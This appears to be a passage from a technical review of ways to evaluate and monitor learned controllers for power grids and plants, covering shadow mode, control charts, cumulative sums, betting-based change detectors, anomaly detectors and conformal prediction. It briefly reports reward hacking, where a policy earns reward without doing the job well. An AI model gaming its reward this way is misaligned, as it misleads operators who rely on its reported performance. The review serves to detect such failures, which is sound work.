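
Unrecorded information causes a different kind of error, which more of the same data cannot fix. Suppose a log contains 100 similar overloads. In 50 of them, the operator waited because factory staff had phoned to say that the factory was about to shut down, and the overload ended after 5 minutes. In the other 50, the operator switched, and the overload lasted 10 minutes. If the phone calls are not in the log, waiting seems better. But if waiting without a shutdown leads to 40 minutes of overload, an advisor that always waits would average 22.5 minutes instead of 5 minutes.

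Voloshin and colleagues say this problem, called confounding, is typical of human decisions. Limited sensors make it more likely. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) leaves forecasts and energy consumption out of its controller's inputs because industrial systems typically have few measurements. An operator on site may know things that a log of so few measurements does not contain.

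Collecting better records is part of the remedy. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) calculates which action probabilities during data collection will give the most accurate estimates later. It mainly applies to recommender systems, where a poor choice does little harm. In a control room, software could choose at random between two plans that both pass the operator's security checks, and record the probabilities. This would give the analyst exact weights, but only for actions that the operator already considers safe.

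### Recent estimates from transport and industry

Recent studies of real operations often rely on models instead. *D³-Subsidy* (2026) evaluates policies for driver subsidies using a simulator and logs from DiDi, a ride-hailing company. To check the simulator, the researchers replayed the company's existing policy in it and compared the result with the records. The average error in daily rides was 7.49 percent. This check is useful but covers only the existing policy, and the simulator could be less accurate for one that sets subsidies at levels the company rarely used.

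*Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) replays recorded production batches in "advisor mode". At each step, the controller recommends an action and then uses its own model to predict what that action would have achieved. Although the inputs are real, the evidence isn't independent, because the same model is used to choose the action and to evaluate it. If the model is wrong about an action, the controller may recommend it because of that error, and the evaluation then repeats the error. Evaluating the actions with a separately built model would be a better test.

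### Silent running

In silent running, or shadow mode, the new system receives live data and makes recommendations, but the software only records them. The existing controller or the operators continue to run the plant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this stage after simulator tests and before a limited live deployment.

Silent running can reveal late data, missing sensors and slow responses, which a clean test set does not contain. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measured this benefit for software upgrades to embodied agents, such as robots. Isolated tests found an average of 24 cases of policy-related drift per run of the experiment, and silent running found 17 more. It also found eight cases of unstable retrying that the isolated tests had missed.

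The period may still be too short to include the situations that matter. If a critical line fails twice a year on average, and the failures are independent, three months of silent running has about a 61 percent chance of including none.

### What agreement with operators measures

The simplest measure from silent running is the agreement rate, the share of steps at which the system recommends what the operators did. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lists it among the evidence for promoting a system to live use, but leaves each field to set its own threshold. The agreement rate differs from the acceptance rate in live use, where operators see the recommendation before they decide and may be influenced by it.

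A high agreement rate can be uninformative when operators rarely act. If operators do nothing at 970 of 1,000 steps and switch at the other 30, an advisor that never recommends switching agrees with them 97 percent of the time. Another advisor, which agrees at 965 of the 970 steps without switching but at only 10 of the 30 switching steps, scores 97.5 percent, although it disagrees with two thirds of the operators' switching decisions. Evaluators should therefore report the agreement rate for the switching steps separately.

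Disagreement between the advisor and the operators is also ambiguous. The advisor may have overlooked a planned outage, or it may have found a better plan than the operators did. Requiring it to agree with them at every step would prevent it from improving on their decisions. The record contains only the outcome of the operators' choice, so it doesn't show which action was better. An analyst could simulate both actions from the recorded state, or ask experts to compare them without saying which came from the advisor.

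Silent running also doesn't show the consequences of the advisor's own decisions. Suppose its plan requires two switching actions, and the operators don't carry out the first. At the next step, the advisor works from the grid state that the operators' choice produced, so nobody learns whether it would have completed its plan successfully.

### A cooling controller in a hotel

Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a learned controller for chilled-water valves that has been running silently on 104 cooling units in a hotel since 19 September 2026. Its successor learns every night from the building's records, and they define measures for it that don't require a simulator. One is the distance between the recommended valve position and the one the existing controller chose. In a replay of 60 days, an early version of the successor drifted 49 to 90 percentage points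 away from the existing controller. The team treated this as a failure and added a penalty for straying too far from the policy already in place.

For smaller differences, distance alone doesn't show which controller is right. Ali and colleagues therefore also count how many departures of at least 5 percentage points go in the physically correct direction, such as opening the valve further when a room is too warm. This separates some errors from possible improvements. But if a controller opened the valve fully in every slightly warm room, those departures would also count as correct, even though they would waste energy. The team also uses fitted Q evaluation, but treats the results as "directional only".

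The silent run has already exposed differences between the training data and the building. The fans of the small fan-coil units were always on in the records but were off in 23 percent of live cycles. A faulty meter currently prevents any assessment of energy use.

Ali and colleagues acknowledge that only a pilot in which the controller moves the valves can show whether it outperforms the existing one, but they claim that their replay tests establish that it is fit to take control. This seems premature for the fan-coil units, because the silently running policy never trained on that type and its recommendations for them jump between extremes. At least 91 of the 104 units in the trial must be fan-coils, since the hotel has only 13 larger units.

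## Live tests on reward and service quality

Once a learned controller runs the plant, analysts can observe the results of its own decisions, which silent running never shows. But they lose the comparison on which most simulation metrics depend. The performance drop D = P₀ − P₁ needs a score without the disturbance, P₀, and a score with it, P₁. A live plant supplies only P₁, so the analyst has to replace P₀ with an estimate P̂₀:

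measured drop = P̂₀ − P₁ = D + (P̂₀ − P₀)

Any error in the estimate changes the measured drop by the same amount. For example, if a controller scores 88 in a stormy week and would have scored 95 without the storm, the true drop is 7 points. If the score without the storm is estimated at 90, the measured drop is only 2 points.

### Substitutes for the missing run

The analyst can take P̂₀ from a past period, but the estimate is wrong if there has been drift since then or if that period had disturbances of its own. Comparing the stormy week only with past weeks of similar demand and wind reduces the error, though it may leave just three or four weeks for comparison.

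A model of the plant, running in parallel on live data, can calculate what would have happened without the disturbance. Small inaccuracies in the model add up, so its error grows over time. Resetting the model to the plant's measured state every five minutes stops this buildup, but each reset also copies the effects of earlier damage into the model. Comparing the plant with the model then shows only the damage done since the last reset.

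The operator can also alternate between the learned controller and another one, for instance day by day. Both controllers are then tested in the same season and on the same grid, though not in the same weather. If daily overload varies with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, a difference of 10 minutes between the controllers reaches two standard errors only after 72 days with each, or almost five months in total. One controller can also affect the other's results, for example when a cooling controller leaves a building warm at midnight and the other has to cool it down. A fault that harms both controllers equally does not change the difference between them, so the comparison does not reveal it.

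A test against a fixed requirement doesn't need an estimate of P₀, but it can't tell whether poor results come from the controller or from difficult conditions that week. Most of the tests below use either a fixed requirement or the mean and standard deviation of a past period.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories have monitored production with control charts for about a century. The analyst takes the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ from a period of normal operation and standardises each new reading x:

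y = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

The three-sigma rule raises an alarm when y is above 3 or below −3. If readings are independent and follow a normal distribution, this happens by chance in 0.27 percent of them, or once in 370.

The rule looks at one reading at a time, so it is slow to detect small, lasting changes. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up the evidence instead:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + y_t − k)

The alarm sounds when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k, usually half the shift the analyst wants to detect, pulls the sum back towards zero while the plant runs normally. A second sum tracks changes in the other direction. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an example in which the mean of simulated readings rises by 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. None of the next eight readings crosses the three-sigma limits, but a cumulative sum with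 k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises an alarm at the fifth.

Three quantities describe any such test. The false-alarm rate is the number of alarms per day or year while nothing is wrong. Its inverse is the mean time between false alarms, which statisticians call the average run length. The detection delay is the time from the start of a degradation to the alarm. The table converts the textbook's average run lengths into time, assuming one reading every five minutes.

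| Lasting shift in the mean | Three-sigma rule | Cumulative sum (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 31 hours | 39 hours |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 13 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 1 standard deviation | 3.7 hours | 52 minutes |
| 2 standard deviations | 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 3 standard deviations | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

The cumulative sum detects small shifts much sooner than the three-sigma rule and gives fewer false alarms. The three-sigma rule is faster only for large shifts, so people often run both, according to the textbook.

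### What fewer false alarms cost

Raising the limit h makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove a lower bound on this cost. For a long mean time between false alarms γ, counted in readings, the worst average delay of any test is at least about

delay ≥ ln γ / I

where I measures how much one reading reveals about the change. For normal readings whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, I = δ²/2. Halving the shift therefore makes the delay four times as long.

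Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, false alarms can be made much rarer without adding much delay. By a standard approximation, raising h from 5 to 10.4 extends the mean time between false alarms from 39 hours to a year. The delay for a shift of one standard deviation only doubles, from 52 minutes to about 105 minutes. To achieve one false alarm a year, the three-sigma rule would need limits of 4.43 standard deviations, and its delay for the same shift would grow from under four hours to more than eleven days.

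If the mean time to a false alarm is one year, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is about 63 percent, assuming independent readings and a fixed limit on each.

### Thirty-nine false alarms a day

A day has 288 five-minute readings, so the three-sigma rule gives 288 × 0.0027 = 0.78 false alarms a day for one indicator. A control room that monitors 50 indicators, such as line loadings, voltages and the controller's reward, would get 39 a day.

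Whether 39 false alarms a day is too many depends on the operator's other work. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance for process plants with central control rooms, sets a target of about one alarm per ten minutes for each operator console, or 144 a day. It rates more than two per ten minutes as poor. The 39 false alarms would make up more than a quarter of the target. The guidance also assumes that an operator needs ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, act and see the effect, so the false alarms would occupy an operator for six and a half hours a day. According to the guidance, poor alarm rates teach operators to ignore alarms, so true alarms lose their value too. If readings were independent, cumulative sums with h = 10.4 would cut the false alarms from 39 a day to about one a week.

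Real readings are correlated, because a line that is heavily loaded at 10:00 is usually still heavily loaded at 10:05. If the analyst knows the true mean and standard deviation, 0.27 percent of readings still fall outside the three-sigma limits, but they arrive in clusters. However, charts for single readings often estimate σ₀ from the differences between successive readings, and correlation makes these differences smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring readings, the limits are only 2.1 true standard deviations from the mean, and false alarms rise from 0.78 to about 10 a day per indicator. With a correlation of 0.9, a third of readings fall outside the limits.

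Correlation between readings can cause false alarms in cumulative sums even when σ₀ is right. Suppose the correlation falls by a constant factor with each extra step between readings. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of a long sum is three times what the formula for independent readings predicts, and at 0.9 it is 19 times. Long runs of slightly high readings then push the sum over its limit although nothing has changed.

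Indicators are also correlated with one another. One hot afternoon can push 30 line loadings over their limits together, which could cause an alarm flood (IChemE's guidance gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example). Alarms could still average 39 a day, with none on most days and several hundred on a few.

Daily load cycles can cause false alarms or hide real faults. Suppose a line's loading averages 0.5 at night and 0.7 by day, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around each level. Alarm limits based on night readings alone are 0.35 and 0.65, so most daytime readings raise an alarm. Limits based on all readings together are about 0.26 and 0.94, and a fault that lifts the daytime loading from 0.7 to 0.85 stays inside them.

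The usual remedy is a separate reference for each time of day, type of day and season, which leaves few readings for each reference. Four years of records contain only about 18 readings for 18:00 on a Monday in January. A standard deviation estimated from 18 readings is typically off by about 17 percent, and if it is 17 percent too low, false alarms become nearly five times as frequent. Subtracting a forecast that accounts for the hour and the weather uses the data better, but the chart then also reacts when the forecast gets worse.

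### Tests that allow checking at any time

Operators monitor live systems continuously, but an ordinary significance test is valid for only one look at a sample of fixed size, and each further look adds another chance of a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) therefore argues that a live test must allow continuous checking without raising the false-alarm rate, and that it should ignore harmless changes in the inputs and respond only to a significant loss of performance.

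One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets. Suppose that the operator requires an overload on at most 10 percent of days. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets each day that the controller is worse than this. The stake W changes according to

W_t = W_{t−1} × [ 1 + λ (X_t − 0.1) ]

where X_t is 1 on a day with an overload and 0 otherwise. With a bet size of λ = 2, an overload multiplies the stake by 2.8 and a clean day multiplies it by 0.8. If overloads occur on exactly 10 percent of days, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5 percent, however often the analyst looks. Three overloads in a row, starting from 1, are enough to raise the alarm, because 2.8³ is about 22.

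If the overload rate rises to 30 percent, the stake typically reaches 20 in about 20 days. At 20 percent, it takes about 109 days, or 67 with the best bet size for that rate. The test doesn't require a normal distribution, but it assumes that the chance of an overload each day is at most 10 percent, whatever happened on earlier days. Storms that last several days can violate this assumption even if the yearly average stays within the limit.

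A single stake also works badly on a controller that starts well and deteriorates later. After 100 good days the stake has shrunk almost to nothing, and gains on the bad days must first make up for those losses. *E-detectors* (2022) solves this by starting a separate stake every day and adding them all up. Saha and Ramdas (2026) state the guarantees in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. If the alarm is raised when the total reaches A, the mean time between false alarms is at least A days, and the chance of a false alarm in the first m days is at most m/A. With A = 1,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 50 days is at most 5 percent.

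An operator might prefer a limit on the chance of any false alarm over the system's whole life. Saha and Ramdas show that this adds a detection delay that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. A stricter guarantee can also make a test too slow to raise an alarm, or keep it from raising one at all. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which studies models that adapt during use, reports that its method controls false alarms but can be overly conservative when performance falls.

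Saha and Ramdas also cover the case where nobody knows the normal level beforehand. Their test compares earlier and later readings, so it needs some readings from before the change. If a controller performs badly from its first day and stays that way, no test of this kind can detect it, because nothing changes. Detecting the problem requires comparing the controller with a fixed requirement or another controller.

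### Weighting the rewards within an episode

Rewards are an attractive quantity to monitor because the software often calculates them anyway. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, designed a test for them that takes correlation within an episode into account. It compares the rewards of a frozen policy with a reference set of earlier episodes. The usual approach averages all the rewards, which gives the noisiest time steps as much weight as the steadiest. Greenberg and Mannor instead calculate

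S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T, with w = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹

Here x_t is the reward at step t of an episode with T steps, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards. 1ᵀ is a row of ones, so each weight is the sum of a column of the inverse of Σ. If rewards at different steps are uncorrelated, each weight is 1 divided by the variance of the reward at that step.

For example, an episode might have two steps with uncorrelated rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 10. If a fault lowers both rewards by 1, the plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the drop is hard to distinguish from noise. The weights are 1 and 0.01, so the weighted sum falls by 1.01 with a standard deviation of about 1, which makes the drop five times as large relative to the noise. Greenberg and Mannor prove that this weighting is optimal if rewards are normally distributed and the fault lowers every step's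 reward equally. For faults that affect only some steps, they developed a second version that concentrates on the steps with the worst results.

To set the alarm threshold, they build many artificial histories by stringing together whole episodes drawn at random from the reference set, which preserves the correlations within each episode. They then run the full sequence of tests on each history and choose the threshold at which 5 percent of the histories trigger an alarm.

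Their experiments used three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a two-dimensional cheetah run, and making a human figure walk. The reference sets contained 3,000 to 10,000 episodes. For each change to the environment, they ran 100 trials of 30 or 50 episodes and compared their tests with a plain mean, a cumulative sum and Hotelling's test, a standard test for changes in several averages at once. The false alarm rate stayed close to 5 percent per trial. When the penalty for movement rose, the new tests detected the change in every trial, usually within a few episodes, while the standard tests had very poor detection rates. On the pendulum, the plain mean detected nothing even when the penalty tripled.

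The weighted tests failed on the pendulum with a longer pole, where most rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly. Running the plain mean, Hotelling's test and the second weighted version in parallel gave reasonable results in every scenario, with a small loss of sensitivity.

On a power grid, a natural episode is a day, so 10,000 reference episodes would take 27 years to collect. Greenberg and Mannor found that 300 episodes gave reasonable results for the cheetah, which would be ten months on a grid. But their method treats episodes as independent draws from one distribution. January days differ from July days, and heat waves last for a week. Drawing days at random would break up the heat waves and make the threshold too sensitive. The method also requires a frozen policy.

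Later, the betting tests replaced assumptions about the distribution with guarantees, but they don't use the pattern of noise within an episode. *DARLING* (2026) builds change detection into the learning agent, which restarts its learning after an alarm. The agent regularly takes random actions to collect evidence, and a control room would be unlikely to accept random switching.

*The Informational Cost of Agency* questions whether rewards are the right signal. In 168 trials with the simulated cheetah, a three-sigma rule on the reward detected only 44.0 percent of disturbances, with a median delay of 184 observation windows. A measure of how closely observations, actions and outcomes depend on one another detected 89.3 percent, with a median delay of 42 windows. The comparison puts rewards at a disadvantage because it uses a simple type of test that Greenberg and Mannor had already improved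 on. The competing monitor also had four channels with the same limits, which gave it more chances both to detect a fault and to raise a false alarm. Still, a policy can partly compensate for a noisy sensor, which leaves little loss of reward for any test to detect.

### Benchmarks from conventional control

Engineers had to judge controllers on live plants long before any of them learned. In 1989 the chemical engineer Thomas Harris proposed an index that takes its reference from the same data as the performance. It suits a controller that holds one quantity at a target, such as a water temperature. Because of the delay between moving a valve and seeing the effect, no controller can remove the influence of the most recent random shocks. The index divides the variance that these shocks cause by the total variance:

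η = unavoidable variance / actual variance

A value of 1 means that no controller could hold the temperature more steadily. To calculate it, the analyst fits a time-series model to the deviations from the target. Suppose that the valve takes effect after two steps and the fitted model is

y_t = e_t + 0.8 e_{t−1} + 0.6 e_{t−2} + 0.3 e_{t−3}

where each e is a new random shock with variance 1. The first two terms are unavoidable and contribute 1 + 0.64 = 1.64. The others add 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45, so η = 1.64 / 2.09, or 0.78.

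If hotter weather doubles the variance of the shocks, both parts double and η remains 0.78. The index therefore partly separates the controller from the weather, which makes it useful without an undisturbed run. But the calculation assumes a nearly linear plant with a known delay, and a learned policy may respond differently to large and small deviations. If the policy changes during the period, the fitted model also mixes several policies. A controller designed to save energy by letting the temperature vary within a permitted range would get a low index even when it works as intended. The index doesn't apply to a switching advisor, which has no single target value.

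For balancing supply and demand, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) uses Control Performance Standard 1, or CPS1. It scores a balancing area, a part of the grid that must match its own generation and demand:

CPS1 = 100% × [ 2 − average(E × ΔF) / ε² ]

E is the area's imbalance, converted into hertz, and ΔF is the deviation of the grid's frequency from its scheduled value. Both are one-minute averages, and ε is a fixed target for the whole interconnected grid. The score must be at least 100 percent over twelve months. In an example with ε = 0.018 hertz, an area generates too little and has E = −0.03 hertz. If the frequency is 0.01 hertz below schedule, the shortfall pushes it lower, and the score for that minute is 107 percent. If the frequency is 0.01 hertz above schedule, the same shortfall pulls it back toward schedule, and the score is 293 percent.

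CPS1 is a fixed requirement that an operator can calculate live, and it measures something the whole grid needs. But it has two weaknesses as a test of a learned controller of power stations. The score covers the entire area, so conventional generators can compensate for a learned controller that is getting worse. It is also averaged over a year, so an area that scores 170 percent on every day but one, and −1,000 percent on that day, still ends the year at 167 percent. A switching advisor could overload lines all year without much effect on the score, since CPS1 measures balance rather than congestion.

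### When reward and service quality diverge

The tests above work on any series of numbers, so the operator has to choose whether to monitor the reward or the service that customers receive. Either can get worse while the other does not, as these invented cases show.

| Change | Reward | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Energy prices rise by half | Falls | Unchanged |
| A temperature sensor starts to read two degrees low | Unchanged or higher | Rooms are too warm |
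| 99 lines each gain 0.01 in spare capacity, and one goes from ρ = 0.95 to 1.10 | Rises by 0.84 | One line is overloaded |

Greenberg and Mannor's experiments contain similar cases. When they raised the penalty for movement, the frozen policy moved exactly as before, and only the penalty term in the reward changed. When they shortened the pendulum, their test raised alarms even though the average reward had gone up. They count this as an advantage because the test detects a small change in the environment before the change does damage, but an operator who had to investigate the alarm might consider it false.

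In *RLOps*, Li and colleagues warn that a policy can earn reward without doing the job well, which is called reward hacking, and that total reward doesn't show how other methods would have performed. They recommend also measuring service quality, such as throughput and latency in a mobile network, and periodically comparing the policy with well-understood controllers. They also suggest retraining when the reward falls below a threshold. However, a rise in energy prices could lower the reward enough to trigger retraining while the policy still works, and the new policy would need testing from the beginning. The faulty temperature sensor shows that service measures have to come from a separate source, such as a second sensor, because errors in the controller's inputs would also affect any measure based on them.

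But good measures of service are often slow to show a change. If the share of days on which customers lose supply doubles from 1 to 2 percent, the betting test with the best bet size takes about 765 days to reach a stake of 20. A reward arrives every five minutes and can reveal a change within hours. So the operator can treat a fall in reward as a reason to investigate, but should base the decision to keep or remove the controller on service. When events are as rare as lost supply, the operator can't wait for statistical proof before deciding, and so also needs more frequent measures of service, such as minutes of overload.

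## Early-warning signals that do not wait for the outcome

Serious failures are too rare to wait for, and even minutes of overload appear only after a bad decision has taken effect. Sometimes other safeguards hide the bad decision. If an advisor recommends leaving an overloaded line alone and the operator switches anyway, the records show a normal hour. If a controller empties a battery too early, a reserve power station may cover the evening peak, and customers notice nothing until a day when there is no reserve. A proxy signal may reveal such problems sooner. It is a quantity, such as how unusual the current inputs are, that can change before performance does but doesn't measure performance itself.

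### Distance from the training data

One common signal is the distance between the current readings and the data on which the policy trained. The Mahalanobis distance d takes account of how much each reading normally varies and how the readings vary together:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current readings, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose two parallel lines each have an average loading of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlation between their loadings is 0.9. If both are at 0.8, d is about 2.1, which is normal for a busy afternoon. If one is at 0.8 and the other at 0.4, d is about 8.9, although each reading is just as far from its own average as before. A sensor may have failed, or somebody may have opened a breaker.

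To compare a whole month with the training data, analysts can use the Wasserstein distance W. For a single quantity it is

W² = ∫₀¹ [Q_now(τ) − Q_train(τ)]² dτ

where Q(τ) is the value below which a share τ of the readings lies. Suppose the flow on a line was equally often 100, 120, 140 and 160 MW in training. If all four levels rise by 20 MW, W is 20 MW. If only the highest level rises, from 160 to 200 MW, W is also 20 MW. On a line with a limit of 190 MW, the first change is harmless and the second causes an overload, but the distance is the same because the formula doesn't include the limit.

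### Inputs outside the domain of use

A detector raises an alarm when such a distance exceeds a set threshold. Simple range checks, such as whether every load lies between 60 and 100 percent of nominal, can miss an unusual combination of individually normal readings, but a detector that scores all readings together can catch it. The detector's quality depends on the share of unfamiliar cases it misses and the share of familiar cases it wrongly flags.

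In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) tested four standard detectors of unfamiliar conditions on a learned controller for a simulated low-voltage network with 907 buses. The detectors scored features from inside the controller's neural network. The unfamiliar episodes included noisy or falsified readings, sudden load surges, and demand patterns from London smart meters. With thresholds that caught 95 percent of these episodes, the detectors also flagged 5.9 to 8.4 percent of the familiar ones.

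Unfamiliar days would probably be much rarer in service than in this test. If one day in 100 is unfamiliar, 1,000 days contain 10 unfamiliar ones, and the detector flags nine or ten of them. At a false-positive rate of 6 percent, it also flags about 59 of the 990 familiar days, so about six out of seven alarms are false.

The detectors' bigger problem is that the controller doesn't necessarily do badly on an unfamiliar day. For each detector, Zhang compared two rankings of the unfamiliar episodes, one by the detector's score and one by how much worse the controller did than a reference policy. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

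| Signal | Correlation with lost reward | Correlation with extra constraint violations |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between networks | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Kernel density estimate | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Gaussian mixture model | −0.22 | 0.04 |

The correlations for the last four signals varied by about 0.2 to 0.35 between trained models, so the small negative values are best read as no relation. These signals reliably identified unusual days but barely predicted how badly the controller would perform. For example, a public holiday with very low demand may be far from the training data but still easy to manage.

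### Disagreement between networks

The signal that did better comes from an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Each network predicts the total reward that the proposed action will earn. In a simplified form, the disagreement is the variance of these predictions:

U = (1/B) × Σ (q_b − q̄)²

B is the number of predictions, q_b is one of them and q̄ is their average. On an ordinary day, four networks might predict 50, 51, 49 and 50, which gives U = 0.5. After several new solar parks open, they might predict 50, 30, 65 and 55, and U rises to 162.5. Networks tend to agree where they had many training examples and extrapolate differently elsewhere. Zhang compares whole predicted distributions of reward, using the squared Wasserstein distance instead of the squared difference.

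The method also averages the variances of the networks' predicted distributions, which measures randomness in the grid itself. On a gusty day, every network may predict the same range of possible rewards, from 30 to 70. More training data wouldn't narrow that range.

In Zhang's design, a conventional optimisation program takes over when the disagreement exceeds a threshold. Zhang collected simulated states in which the learned policy did clearly worse than the reference, and set the threshold so that 10 percent of them fell below it. In the test, the conventional program took over in 75.8 percent of episodes and removed 94.0 percent of the excess constraint cost. A random trigger used equally often would have removed at most about 76 percent on average, so the signal helps identify the harmful episodes. But an operator would have little reason to install a learned controller that hands over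 to the conventional program on three days out of four. Letting 20 percent of the bad states fall below the threshold reduced the handovers to 61.5 percent of episodes and the cost removed to 88.0 percent. The threshold must also be reset for every newly trained ensemble, because the raw scores aren't comparable between ensembles.

An ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer. If every network learned in a simulator that underestimates line loadings by 3 percent, all of them may confidently predict a good result for an action that overloads the real line.

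### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction adds a margin to any prediction, based on its past errors. The analyst collects n past cases that played no part in training and sorts the errors by size. For a permitted miss rate α, the margin q is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α) in the list, rounded up:

interval = prediction ± q

With 99 past hours and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.04 and the predicted loading is 0.93, the interval runs from 0.89 to 0.97, entirely below the line's limit of 1. An interval extending above 1 would justify a warning.

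*Enhancing Electricity-System Resilience with Adaptive Robust Optimization and Conformal Uncertainty Characterization* (2025) calculates conformal prediction intervals for power outages in each region and for the total across regions. *Conformal Margins for Electrical Transmission Capacity Under Fixed Balancing Policies* (2026) bases its intervals on observed deviations in line loading. The AI4REALNET project has also worked on conformal prediction, according to CORDIS.

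The interval contains the true value with a probability of at least 1 − α, whatever the prediction model and however the errors are distributed. This holds if the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Drift breaks this condition, and a new controller can also break it by moving the grid into states that were rare before.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the average across all hours. If 20 percent of hours are stormy, intervals that contain the true value in every calm hour but in only half of the stormy ones still reach 90 percent coverage overall.

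*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) shows how badly the guarantee can fail when conditions change. A control room has to check what would happen if it lost any one line, but a full calculation for every outage takes too long. A fast approximation therefore gives each outage a danger score, and the control room skips the full calculation for those below a threshold. Manoharan calibrated the threshold on past data so that at most 15 percent of the skipped outages would overload a line. This limit held on a test grid with 300 buses, but on grids with 118 and 1,354 buses the share rose to between 50 and 86 percent as conditions shifted.

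The cause was a proxy that did not reflect the danger. Under stressed conditions on the largest grid, the approximation predicted no overload for 97 percent of a group of outages that would all have caused one. Continually adjusting the threshold could not bring the share of harmful outages among those skipped below about 50 percent, because the scores didn't separate harmful outages from harmless ones.

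Manoharan's remedy is a random audit. In each control period, the software runs the full calculation on a random sample of outages and accepts a threshold only if the sample supports the 15 percent limit. In the simplest case, 19 audited outages below the threshold are enough for 95 percent confidence if none causes an overload, by the same formula as for clean episodes. The method stayed within the limit on all three grids and avoided 29 to 75 percent of the full calculations. It limits the share of harmful outages among those skipped, but any single skipped outage may still be dangerous. Manoharan tested the method with an optimisation-based controller and left tests with a trained controller to future work.

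### Changes in actions and their results

A policy's actions can also serve as a signal. The analyst compares how often the policy takes each action a now and in a reference period:

D = ½ × Σ |p_now(a) − p_ref(a)|

Suppose an advisor used to recommend no action 97 percent of the time, plan A 2 percent and plan B 1 percent. This month the figures are 90, 2 and 8 percent, so D is 0.07. A faulty sensor may be making a line look overloaded, or planned maintenance may have made plan B the right choice. If the system is still learning, its policy may also have changed.

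*Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna et al., 2024) looks for patterns in about 40,000 failures of three controllers in the Grid2Op simulator. In one group of failures, the controller had changed the layout of 5.5 substations on average. This group contained 61 and 58 percent of the failures of the two learned controllers, but only 10 percent of the failures of the third, which never acts. An operator might therefore want an alarm when many substations are no longer in their normal layout. But runs in this group lasted longest before failing, which gave the controllers more time to make changes. Since the analysis covered only failures, it doesn't show how many changes successful runs contain.

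Readings and actions can both look normal while the relation between them changes. *The Informational Cost of Agency* proposes a measure of this relation, called bipredictability:

P = MI(S, A; S′) / [ H(S) + H(A) + H(S′) ]

S is the observation, A is the action and S′ is the next observation. H is entropy, the uncertainty of a quantity in bits. MI is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing S and A reduces the uncertainty about S′. P can't exceed 0.5, and it averaged 0.33 for the trained agents in the preprint before any disturbance.

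For example, suppose a line's reading is high half the time, and the advisor switches exactly when it is high. If the next reading is always low after switching and always high otherwise, S, A and S′ each have an entropy of one bit, MI is also one bit, and P is 1/3. If a new power line opens and the usual result then fails to occur 10 percent of the time, MI falls to 0.53 bits and P to 0.18. High readings and switching are as frequent as before, so a distance measure on the inputs would miss this change.

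The preprint's monitor applies the three-sigma rule to P and three related measures, and raises an alarm when any of them crosses its limits. A new observation window starts every 50 steps. If each step took five minutes, as on the example grid, the monitor's median delay of 42 windows would be about 7 days, and the 184 windows for reward would be about 32 days. Such a monitor could help detect a slowly deteriorating sensor, but it would be too slow for an overload that operators have to clear within minutes.

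The preprint acknowledges that it has no dedicated analysis of false alarms, and a rough estimate suggests that this matters a great deal. Each trial continues for about 36,000 steps after the disturbance begins, or 120 non-overlapping windows. If the windows were independent and normally distributed, one signal would cross its limits by chance in 28 percent of trials (1 − 0.9973¹²⁰), and at least one of four independent signals would do so in 73 percent. The real windows overlap and the four signals are related, so the actual rates could differ considerably. Still, chance may account for a good part of the monitor's 89.3 percent detection rate. It is fairer to compare reward, which detected 44.0 percent of disturbances, with the individual signals, which detected 69 to 73 percent. The advantage is therefore probably real, but smaller than the gap between 89.3 and 44.0 percent suggests.

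None of the tests resembled infrastructure. All 168 trials used a simulated running cheetah with 17 observed values and 6 actions, and the supporting evidence comes from language-model dialogue, image recognition and a double pendulum. Even with only 17 values, the researchers had to sort each one into just three bins, because four gave unreliable estimates. One observation of the grid that Lehna and colleagues studied contains 4,295 values. An advisor that acts at 3 percent of steps would also act only about nine times in a window of 300 steps, which gives very little evidence about what its actions achieve.

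### A contest in warning of failure

The signals described so far indicate that something has changed. In a 2021 contest in the L2RPN series, controllers had to warn that they were about to fail. In the talk *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, Marot (2022) explained that earlier entries were still far from good enough to run a grid alone, so the organisers wanted an assistant that could alert the operator when it was in trouble.

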